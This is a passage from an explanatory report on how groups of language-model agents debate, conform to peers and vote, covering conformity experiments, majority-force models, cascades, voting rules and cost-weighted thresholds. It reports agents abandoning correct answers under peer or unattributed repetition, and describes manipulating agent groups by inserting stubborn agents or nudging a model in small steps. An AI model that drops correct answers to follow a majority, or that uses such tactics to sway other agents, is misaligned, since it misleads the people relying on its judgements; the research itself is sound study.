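| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
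| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored lower than revising alone in every row and used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. The worst result was Ministral's on GSM-Hard, where agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses.

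Qwen's agents corrected one another on GSM-Hard, where 18.8% of wrong answers became right after an exchange and only 6.9% of right answers became wrong. The debating group was still less accurate than the group that revised alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to the final vote, which can discard correct answers once agents have drifted towards the most common answer. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that agents working alone also correct their mistakes. Debate also produced more agreement (83.5% of agents gave the most common answer, against 73.0% when they revised alone), which could make a less accurate group look more reliable.

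This was a simple form of debate in which the agents had no special roles and each saw only a shortened version of its peers' reasoning, about 140 tokens long. A different design might do better, but it should have to beat both a single answer and an answer that an agent has revised alone.

### Recording the vote before and after

Discussion is most likely to be worthwhile when agents hold different evidence, or when their first answers differ and they can tell a good argument from a bad one. It helps little when the first vote is nearly unanimous or when agents mostly follow the majority. A designer can find out which situation applies by running the group on questions with known answers and saving every agent's answer after every round.

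Suppose the first vote is right on 210 of 300 questions. On another 40, at least one agent is right but the vote is wrong, and on the remaining 50 no agent is right. After one round of discussion, the vote becomes right on 14 of the 40 and 2 of the 50, but wrong on 9 of the 210. Discussion has corrected 16 decisions and spoiled 9, so accuracy rises from 70.0% to 72.3%. Zhao and colleagues use the same breakdown, which shows whether a group lacks correct proposals, fails to recognise them, or spoils decisions that were already right.

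The net gain here is seven questions, which isn't much evidence. If discussion were equally likely to repair or damage a decision, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would still occur about 23% of the time. The designer should also give the same questions to agents that revise alone, and to a larger vote that uses as many tokens as the debate.

Individual answers are worth tracking too. Suppose discussion corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 8% of right ones. If the agents start out right 80% of the time, then in every 100 answers, discussion corrects 4 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 6.4 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy falls. According to a formula in *PACE*, discussion with these rates lowers average accuracy whenever the agents start above 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.08), or about 71%.

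The saved rounds also show when to stop the discussion. In one of Zhao and colleagues' four-agent groups, the first vote was right on 72.3% of 300 questions, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%, so the vote had improved, but no correct minority remained on any question to win the others over.

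## How agents come to follow one another

A record of every round of a discussion shows which agents changed their answers, but not why. An agent may have read a better argument or noticed its own mistake. Or it may have adopted an answer because other agents held it, which psychologists call conformity. The reason matters for the final count, because a vote copied from the majority adds no new evidence.

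### Measuring conformity

Most experiments follow a design that the psychologist Solomon Asch used in the 1950s. He asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all named the same wrong line. People repeated the actors' answer about 32% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted this design for 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, it received the question again in a new conversation, along with answers from seven supposed participants who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. The models switched to that option 13.3% of the time. They switched more often on tasks they found hard. When they were instructed to explain their reasoning before answering,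 they switched only 6.7% of the time.

The comparison with people is rough, because Asch's participants could see which line was right, whereas a model that answers an exam question correctly once may have guessed. One small model, Llama 3.2-3B, also raises the average. It conformed 40.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Without it, the average is about 10.8%.

Group labels unrelated to the question also affected how often the models conformed. When the prompt assigned a model to "Group Blue", it conformed 16.4% of the time if the wrong peers were also blue and 4.2% if they were green. A single correct peer reduced conformity much less than it had among Asch's participants. When the six wrong peers belonged to the model's own group and the correct peer belonged to a different one, conformity rose to 21.4% on average across three kinds of group.

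### When following others is reasonable

Suppose an agent is 60% sure that the answer to a two-option question is B. Three peers all say A. Each peer is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. By Bayes' rule, the odds on A become (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 8.5 to 1, so the agent should switch. An agent that was 99% sure of B should keep its answer, because A would have only an 11% chance of being right. If the three peers always make the same mistakes, their answers count as one, and the first agent should be only 61% sure of A.

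A switch is more worrying when the agent was sure beforehand. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by asking seven models each question 50 or 100 times. They treated a model as certain if it gave the same answer every time. A user then suggested a new, wrong option, and the model could keep its answer or switch. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when it had been certain and 21.9% when it had not. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%. On medical diagnosis, certainty made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, which switched 16.6% of the time when certain and 18.1% when uncertain.

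These rates may not apply to groups of agents, because the pressure came from a user and developers train models to be agreeable to users. A model that gives the same answer 100 times is consistent, but it may still be wrong.

The strongest current models follow peers too, though mainly towards answers they were already somewhat likely to give. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model filled each blank 100 times, to measure how often it chose each word. It then chose from a list of four words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten participants had all picked a word it chose less often.

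With ten participants, the models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often when it was one of their own regular choices, 30 points more often when they had never produced it but it gave the sentence much the same meaning, and no more often when it changed the meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 moved least towards its own alternative words (33 points) and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved most (73 points). These moves are not mistakes, since several words can fit a blank. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that someone could exploit the pattern by leading a model away from its own view in a series of small, plausible steps.

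Adding peers doesn't always increase the pressure to conform. In that experiment, ten participants had about the same effect as five. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the number of agents sharing an opinion dropped from six to three, but Qwen2-72B conformed more to five agents than to six.

### Changes that need no peer

When a prompt shows a model six peers giving the same answer, it also repeats that answer six times, so either the peers or the repetition could sway the model. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two effects in six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After a model had answered, they inserted six lines asserting an answer and asked again. In one version, the lines stated the answer without attributing it to anyone.

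| Who asserted the answer | Right answers abandoned when the lines were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the lines were right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named people who sounded fairly sure | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

The models abandoned 10.3% of their right answers when Hu and Qu only asked them to double-check, and 15.2% when the lines asserted an option that did not exist. Most of the apparent conformity therefore came from reading a possible answer several times, and the expert panel added about 13 points. A group whose agents repeat one another can produce the same effect even if no new agent joins the majority.

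The 66.5% rate is also five times what Soffer and colleagues found with seven peers, using different models and prompts. A conformity rate depends on both the model and the prompt, so a designer can't rely on one measured in another experiment.

Some agents change their answers when asked to reconsider, even if they haven't seen any other agent's answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. When the researchers asked each agent to reconsider alone, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer after the agent saw its peers' answers. Without the first step, a researcher would have seen 47% of answers change after contact with peers and might have attributed all of these changes to conformity.

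Following a peer was about as likely to help as to harm. Of the 960 answer changes that Hao and colleagues attribute to peers, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

### What an agent still represents after it gives in

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may still compute the facts behind its own answer. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. After a model had answered correctly alone, three scripted peers gave an answer that fit a different intermediate step, such as Rome for Italy, and nobody mentioned either country.

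Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the peers on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama 3.1-8B on 90%. Ni and Zou then examined the models' internal activity at the start of the second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a network's middle layers into the words the model is disposed to produce. They checked how often the original step, such as Spain, ranked among the top 100 tokens, and compared this with the rate for an unrelated control.

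Among agents that had given in, the original step appeared more often than the control by 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma and 22 for Qwen3.6-27B, but only 3 for Llama. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's own first answer from it, the gap was 25 to 43 points in all four models.

An agent can thus answer "Rome" while its network still represents Spain. This doesn't show that the agent privately believes the answer is Madrid, because the question alone is enough for a model to compute "Spain", and agents that gave in also represented the step behind the peers' answer. The 85-point figure comes from only about 50 cases, because Qwen3.5-4B rarely gave in. When Ni and Zou also strengthened the original step inside the network, agents returned to their first answer in the two Qwen models but not in the others. In at least some models, then, a unanimous last round overstates how much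 the agents agree on the underlying facts.

### The majority force

In most of these experiments, the researchers scripted the peers. In a real group, every agent can influence the others, so a slight tendency to follow the majority can grow into complete agreement. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) studies how this happens. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless labels. A program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it every other agent's current label and asks it to choose again. The agents have no memory of earlier choices, and the prompt doesn't tell them to agree.

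Let m be the number of agents with the first label minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for full agreement. The probability that an agent chooses the first label is approximately

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

The number β is the majority force. At β = 0, the agent picks at random, and as β rises, it follows even slight majorities more reliably.

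Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first label, so m = 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses that label with probability 0.69, which is above its current share of 0.60, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the majority tends to shrink. The threshold between these two behaviours is β = 1.

The Curie–Weiss model in physics uses the same formula to describe a simple magnet. Each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of all the others, while heat disturbs the alignment. A high β corresponds to a low temperature, at which most atoms end up pointing the same way.

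Full agreement takes a stronger force than β = 1, because at that strength some agents keep straying from the majority. When everyone else agrees, an agent strays with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of N agents therefore averages one stray per round of updates when β is about half the natural logarithm of N, which is the threshold De Marzo and colleagues use. That threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

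In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, the tendency to follow the majority (β) weakens as the group grows, so each has a critical size above which full agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the level needed for full agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

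De Marzo and colleagues link larger critical group sizes to more capable models. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) proposes a narrower explanation, that models in large groups can no longer detect a weak majority. The models it tested still recognised a majority of 75% at every group size. However, De Marzo and colleagues found no comparable decline when models only had to count, which suggests that perception is only part of the explanation.

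A strong majority force helps when agents only need to agree on a label, no matter which one, but on a factual question the majority may be wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on this research, describes a follow-up by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia that used easy visual tasks. The models answered perfectly on their own but began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had chosen those answers. They conformed more to "scientists" and "judges" than to "kids" and "chatbots".

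### Groups that settle against their own preference

On a value question, agents usually favour one side before they see anyone else's opinion. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added this bias to the formula as a second number, h:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta(m + h)) + 1\right]$$

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses the favoured opinion 60% of the time, and a group that starts evenly divided will usually settle on it. But if nearly everyone starts with the other opinion, the group tends to stay there, with about 96% of agents holding the opinion they favour less. For β = 2, a group can get stuck this way only if h is below about 0.27. If the bias is stronger, the agents drift back to the opinion they prefer.

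De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. When fifty Gemma agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on the first. When 90% of them started with the second, nearly every run ended with the second. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the agents always returned to renewable energy.

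The paper calls the stuck groups "misaligned", meaning that they have settled on an opinion other than the one they choose from an even start, regardless of which opinion is better.

Agents that never change their answer can push a group into such a state. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 of them to the 50 Gemma agents, and the group switched sides on the gender question. It didn't switch back when the 35 were removed, because each remaining agent still saw a majority for the new opinion. The researchers describe the number of agents needed for such an attack as small, although the 35 made up 41% of the enlarged group. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

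The conventions that Ashery and colleagues studied can tip in a similar way. Once a population in their letter game had settled on a letter, a committed minority that kept choosing a different one could shift the convention for the whole group.

### Runaway cascades

When agents answer in turn, the first few can decide the outcome even if everyone reasons well. Suppose each agent has private evidence that points to the right one of two answers 70% of the time, and can see all earlier answers. If the first two agents agree, the third should follow them whatever its own evidence suggests, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later agent is in the same position, so the rest of the group copies the first two. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two start over.

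Two agents in a row are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, however many agents it has. A majority vote among nine agents who decided separately would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, looked for cascades among AI agents by repeating the 2006 Music Lab experiment, a well-known study of people. They tested 13 models on 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four songs to recommend. Some populations saw no recommendation counts, while others saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles either in random order or ranked by popularity. For each model, they ran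 eight separate populations of 720 agents with each of these two orderings.

Two populations of the same model produced nearly identical rankings without counts, but with counts their rankings diverged depending on the early choices. For all 13 models, when the titles were ranked by popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the population without counts did. On average, the models' recommendations moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's downloads had in 2006 when titles were in random order, and about four times as far when they were ranked. Human populations had also tended to correct early mistakes as more people took part, but the models did so less.

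More capable models were influenced less. GPT-5 stayed close to the human level with ranked titles, while Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far as people had. The comparison with people is rough, because they listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the models read the lyrics of different songs. The comparison between models with and without counts is much more reliable, because it used the same models and songs.

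### Private answers, hidden counts and recorded dissent

The simplest protection is to have every agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. Soffer and colleagues recommend doing this and counting the answers before any discussion. Given the martingale result, a later round of discussion often adds little to that count. Committing to answers privately stops discussion from creating new shared mistakes, but it doesn't remove the ones the agents already share.

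Showing an agent its own first answer during the discussion may also help it resist its peers. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to Ni and Zou's scripted peers on 8% of questions when it could see its first answer, compared with 89% when the answer was hidden. This result comes from one small model, so a designer should test the effect before relying on it.

Hashemi and colleagues' results support hiding vote counts while agents are still choosing. If agents have to see the counts, a random order is safer than a ranking, which moved choices further from independent ones in 12 of the 13 models. Hiding the totals won't help much if agents can still read the same answer six times, as Hu and Qu found with unattributed lines. A program could show each distinct answer once, with the best argument for it, and keep the count for the final vote. Removing labels such as "expert" or "same model" would remove another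 influence unrelated to the argument.

Recording dissent can help readers judge an agent's final vote, though it doesn't stop the agent from giving in. If a log shows that an agent moved from B to A after reading four answers of A and no new argument, a reader can discount its final vote. Given Ni and Zou's findings, it may also help to ask agents for their premises, since an agent that has switched its answer to "Rome" might still name Spain as the country. None of these experiments tested whether such a record improves decisions.

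The majority is sometimes right, which is a difficulty for all attempts to make agents more independent. In Hu and Qu's table, the expert panel made models abandon more right answers and correct more wrong ones, by almost the same amount. Soffer and colleagues cite work by Qu, Fu and Hu in which reasoning before answering made models less likely to accept a consensus, whether it was wrong or correct.

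Hao and colleagues tested an intervention aimed at agents that seemed likely to adopt a peer's answer. It didn't use information about which answers were right, and it reduced harmful and helpful changes alike, so accuracy did not measurably improve. In their earlier counts, changes corrected 349 answers and spoiled 295, for a net gain of 54. Halving both numbers would also halve the gain, to 27.

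A useful remedy has to block more switches to wrong answers than to right ones, and GPT-4o has some ability to tell the two apart. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers supported an agent's first answer, agents with a wrong answer and at least one correct peer switched to the right answer about 33% of the time, while agents with a right answer switched to a wrong one about 24% of the time. The number of correct peers had a much larger effect. In a separate test with four scripted peers, agents were right 14% of the time when one peer was right and 89% when three were. A test of any remedy therefore needs questions on which most peers are right as well as questions on which most are wrong, because an agent that ignored its peers would get a perfect score on the second kind alone.

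## Choosing a voting rule and a threshold

Once the agents have given their final answers, a voting rule turns those answers into a decision. With two options, the obvious rule is to choose the one that more than half of the agents support. With three or more, there may be no such option, and different rules can pick different winners from the same votes.

### Counting the same votes in different ways

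Suppose nine agents have to decide which of three possible causes of a software fault the engineers should investigate first. Each agent ranks all three.

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

No cause has a majority. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, picks A with four votes out of nine.

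Instant runoff also starts with first choices. If no option has a majority, it removes the option with the fewest votes and passes each of those votes to that agent's next choice. It repeats this until one option has a majority. Here it removes B, which has two votes. Both of B's supporters rank C second, so C beats A by five votes to four.

The Borda count gives each option points based on its place in each agent's ranking. With three options, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place none. B gets 4 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 11 points, while A and C get 8 each. B wins despite having the fewest first choices, because no agent ranks it last.

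B also wins both of its head-to-head comparisons, since five agents rank it above A and six rank it above C. An option that beats every rival head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner. A loses both of its comparisons by five to four, so plurality picked the only cause that a majority ranks below each alternative. The Borda count doesn't always pick the Condorcet winner, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, theorists still disagree about whether the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner should be chosen when they differ.

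Approval voting lets each agent name every option it finds acceptable, and the option with the most approvals wins. The rankings above don't determine the winner, because they don't show which options each agent finds acceptable. B wins if all nine agents approve their top two, while A wins if each approves only its favourite. C wins with five approvals if the two B supporters also approve C and the other agents approve only their favourites.

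Under cumulative voting, each agent divides a fixed number of points among the options. Suppose each has 10 points. The A supporters give 6 to A and 4 to B, the C supporters give 7 to C and 3 to B, and the B supporters give 8 to B and 2 to C. B wins with 41 points, against 25 for C and 24 for A.

The voting method and the order of the options can also affect how language models vote, as Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) found with GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 in *LLM Voting*. A designer can at least shuffle the options separately for each agent, so that the same option doesn't always benefit from its position.

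### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Each of these rules can give results that look wrong, which raises the question of whether a better rule exists. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions. His theorem covers rules that turn the agents' rankings into a group ranking, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their standard form:

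- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every agent ranks X above Y, the group ranking does too.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no agent whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of X and Y depends only on how the agents rank X against Y.

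With more than two options, no rule satisfies all five.

Deciding each pair of options by majority vote fails the social ordering condition. If three agents rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

The Borda count fails independence. In the software example, suppose the four A supporters change their ranking from ABC to ACB. Every agent still ranks A and B in the same order, but B drops from 11 points to 7 and falls behind A, which still has 8. A rule that adopts one agent's ranking as the group's satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship.

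The theorem doesn't show that every group decision is arbitrary. It doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options, and it doesn't establish how often a particular rule will go wrong. A designer can also avoid the result by giving up one of the theorem's conditions, for example by using the Borda count.

Some questions limit the rankings that can occur. Suppose five agents must rate a fault's severity as low, medium or high, and each likes a rating less the further it lies from its own favourite on either side. Such preferences are called single-peaked. With an odd number of agents, pairwise majority voting then always produces a ranking, and the median agent's favourite wins. If two agents favour low, one medium and two high, the group chooses medium.

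Scores and grades carry more information than the rankings in Arrow's framework, so using them is another way to avoid his impossibility result. But adding up scores assumes that the agents use the scale in the same way. An 8 from one agent may express no more confidence than a 6 from another.

None of the five conditions is about whether the chosen answer is true. A rule can violate one of them and still produce the right answer to most factual questions, so accuracy has to be measured separately.

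### How much the rule affects accuracy

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues applied six voting rules to the same ranked ballots from groups of ten copies of a model. The rules were plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count and three less familiar methods. Eight models took three multiple-choice exams, and in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and exam, the best and worst rules scored within one percentage point of each other. The largest gap was 2.3 points, for Llama 3 8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The Borda count scored 24.5% there and plurality 22.2%. With GPT-4 on MMLU, plurality scored 82.5% and the other five rules all scored 81.9%.

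The gaps are probably small because copies of one model often share a first choice. When more than half of the agents rank the same answer first, plurality and instant runoff both choose it, but the Borda count can choose another. If five agents rank the answers ABC and four rank them BCA, A has a majority of first choices, but B wins the Borda count by 13 points to 10.

The type of ballot affected accuracy more than the method of counting votes. When copies of Mistral 7B scored the answers instead of ranking them, their accuracy on the ARC-Challenge exam was 53.1%, compared with 71.0% for one randomly chosen ranking. With Llama 3 70B, however, scoring beat all six ranked methods on all three exams. Designers therefore need to test the type of ballot on the model that will use it.

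The rules also differ in how they order the answers below the winner. The Borda count was among the best at placing wrong answers at the bottom, while plurality was weaker. Borda would therefore be preferable when the group has to produce a shortlist for a person.

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving all ten ballots to another agent and letting it decide. With GPT-4 on MMLU, this scored 82.1%, slightly below plurality. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 36.5%, compared with 45.9% for a plain count of the ballots.

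### Voting compared with consensus

A discussion can end in a vote or run until enough agents agree. *Voting or Consensus?* tested four voting rules and three consensus thresholds with groups of three Llama 3 8B agents. The table compares the voting and consensus averages with the score of a single agent that reasons before answering. The voting average excludes approval voting, which failed to reach a decision in 59% of cases because agents tended to approve every answer.

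| Test | Type of task | One agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reasoning | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

All scores are percentages of correct answers except those for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

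On average, consensus led by 2.8 points on knowledge tasks and voting by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks. Voting's lead varied widely, from 0.2 points on StrategyQA to 13.1 on SQuAD and 26.4 on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. The advantage of consensus on knowledge tasks is uncertain, because its 2.3-point lead on MMLU is about the size of the variation between runs, though its lead on MMLU-Pro is larger.

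The paper suggests that consensus helps with knowledge because several agents check the same statement, and that voting helps with reasoning because it lets the group explore several lines of thought. But voting groups also talked for longer, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 for consensus groups, so some of the difference in performance may come from the length of the discussion rather than the decision rule.

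Consensus did have an advantage on SQuAD questions whose answer was missing from the text, and stricter thresholds did even better. That caution may help a group that needs to recognise when it can't answer.

*L-MAD* compared ranked voting with consensus on questions about Japanese law in 2026. Each question included one or more legal articles and a statement, and the agents had to decide whether the articles supported the statement. For example, one article lets an adult under guardianship buy daily necessities, so a statement that the guardian can cancel such a purchase is wrong. Three agents debated each question, then either cast ranked votes or kept debating until they agreed.

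| Model | One answer | Vote over three separate answers | Debate, then voting | Debate to consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 80.7% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 83.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.9% | 73.1% | 68.5% | 64.5% |

Consensus did better than voting with the two larger models but worse with the two 8-billion-parameter models. *L-MAD* attributes this to smaller models accepting one another's mistakes too easily, while larger models can find and correct errors in an argument.

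Results from four models are weak evidence for a rule about model size. The three tests contained 264 questions, so the two-point gap for Qwen3-8B is five or six questions. In *Voting or Consensus?*, an 8-billion-parameter model did better with consensus on knowledge tasks, so the type of task may matter as much as the size of the model. Two of the four models in the table did best without any debate.

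A strict consensus requirement can also leave a group stuck with its previous decision. In *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024), three GPT-4o-mini agents divided three kinds of goods over ten rounds, with each agent valuing a different kind most. Under unanimity, the division stayed the same in 93% of rounds, and the group ended with 48% of the greatest possible total benefit, compared with 77% to 80% under the other five rules.

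Unanimity produced the most equal outcome. The worst-off agent got 88% as much benefit as the best-off, compared with 58% to 67% under the other rules. This veto power can protect an agent whose interests differ from the group's, but it is harder to justify when all the agents want the same thing, such as a correct answer. Groups found good divisions sooner with ranked and rated ballots, averaging 77% and 74% of the maximum over the first three rounds, compared with 64% under both majority and plurality voting.

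### How many votes a claim should need

When a group decides whether to accept a claim, it can mistakenly accept a false one or reject a true one. A simple majority suits a group that considers both mistakes equally bad and receives as many true claims as false ones. Otherwise, the group needs a different threshold.

Let κ be the odds that a claim is false before anyone votes, multiplied by how many times worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. The group should accept the claim if the votes it received are more than κ times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. If half of the claims are false and a false acceptance is 16 times as bad as a false rejection, κ is 16. It is also 16 if four out of five claims are false and a false acceptance is four times as bad.

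Suppose five independent agents each judge 80% of claims correctly, whether the claims are true or false. An approval is then four times as likely for a true claim as for a false one (0.8 / 0.2), and a rejection is four times as likely for a false claim. With k approvals, the votes favour the claim by

$$\frac{4^k}{4^{5-k}} = 4^{2k-5}$$

to 1. Three approvals give 4 to 1, four give 64 to 1 and five give 1,024 to 1. At κ = 16, the claim therefore needs four votes.

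The weighted error for each threshold, in the last column, shows why. It is the share of true claims rejected plus 16 times the share of false claims accepted.

| Approvals needed | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 0.67% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% | 0.68 |

Rejecting every claim without reading it would give a loss of 1.00, so a simple majority is hardly better than having no agents. The four-vote rule rejects about a quarter of true claims, so the group may want to send claims with three approvals for a further check instead of discarding them.

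Less accurate agents need a larger margin. If each agent is right 70% of the time, a vote of four to one favours the claim by only (0.7 / 0.3)³, or 12.7 to 1, so all five have to approve it. These calculations also treat each claim separately, but a group that votes on logically linked claims one at a time can accept a set that contradicts itself.

### How shared mistakes change the threshold

A vote is weaker evidence when agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the five agents are still right 80% of the time on average, but a fifth of the claims are misleading. Each agent judges 40% of the misleading claims correctly and 90% of the others. Exactly four agents now approve 27.8% of true claims and 5.2% of false ones, so a four-to-one vote favours the claim by about 5 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. A unanimous vote favours it by about 30 to 1. At κ = 16, the group now needs all five votes.

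Dependence between agents can justify a looser rule as well as a stricter one. If a false rejection were 16 times as bad as a false acceptance, five independent agents should accept a claim with two approvals. With the same misleading claims, one approval would be enough, because the four rejections might reflect a single shared mistake.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how much this matters in practice. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, marking mathematical solutions, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. They formed groups of three to nine agents and chose thresholds for values of κ between 0.25 and 4. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of the questions and measured the loss from the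 resulting decisions on the other half.

On a scale that multiplies the relative cost by 100, majority voting had a cost of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by cost, while assuming that the agents were independent, reduced this to 52.50, and including the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in 40.9% of cases, but about four-fifths of the total saving came from taking the costs into account. A designer who has no estimate of the correlations can therefore still reduce the cost considerably by replacing the default majority with a threshold that reflects the costs. The test questions came from the same four benchmarks as those used for the estimates, so the savings may be smaller on unfamiliar material.

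Li and Hai also show that a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one when agents' errors are more closely linked on false claims than on true ones. Suppose 5% of false claims fool all five agents, perhaps because a widely copied source contains the same error. On all other claims the agents are independent and 80% accurate. A unanimous vote then favours a claim by only 6.5 to 1, while a four-to-one vote favours it by 67 to 1, since the single rejection shows that the claim isn't one of those that fool everyone. A rule that accepts any claim with at least four votes treats these two results the same.

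### Reporting the margin

The average accuracy of a majority vote can be very different from the reliability of a particular decision. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time if a coin toss settles ties. But when they split eight to six, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time.

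Six of the eight votes cancel the six on the other side, which leaves a margin of two. The odds that the majority is right are (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, the same as if only two advisers had voted and both had agreed. A nine-to-five split raises the probability that it is right to 96.7%, and a ten-to-four split to 99.4%. With these 14 advisers, an eight-to-six split happens on about 15% of questions.

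Some disagreement is normal even in an excellent group. Sasahara and colleagues define visible dissent as at least two votes on each side. With 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet visible dissent occurs on about 61% of questions. If each adviser is less than 80% accurate, visible dissent becomes more likely than a correct majority once the group is large enough. At 70% accuracy, this first happens with 14 advisers. A reader who sees only that the group disagreed may therefore distrust a sound decision. The vote count would show how much the disagreement matters.

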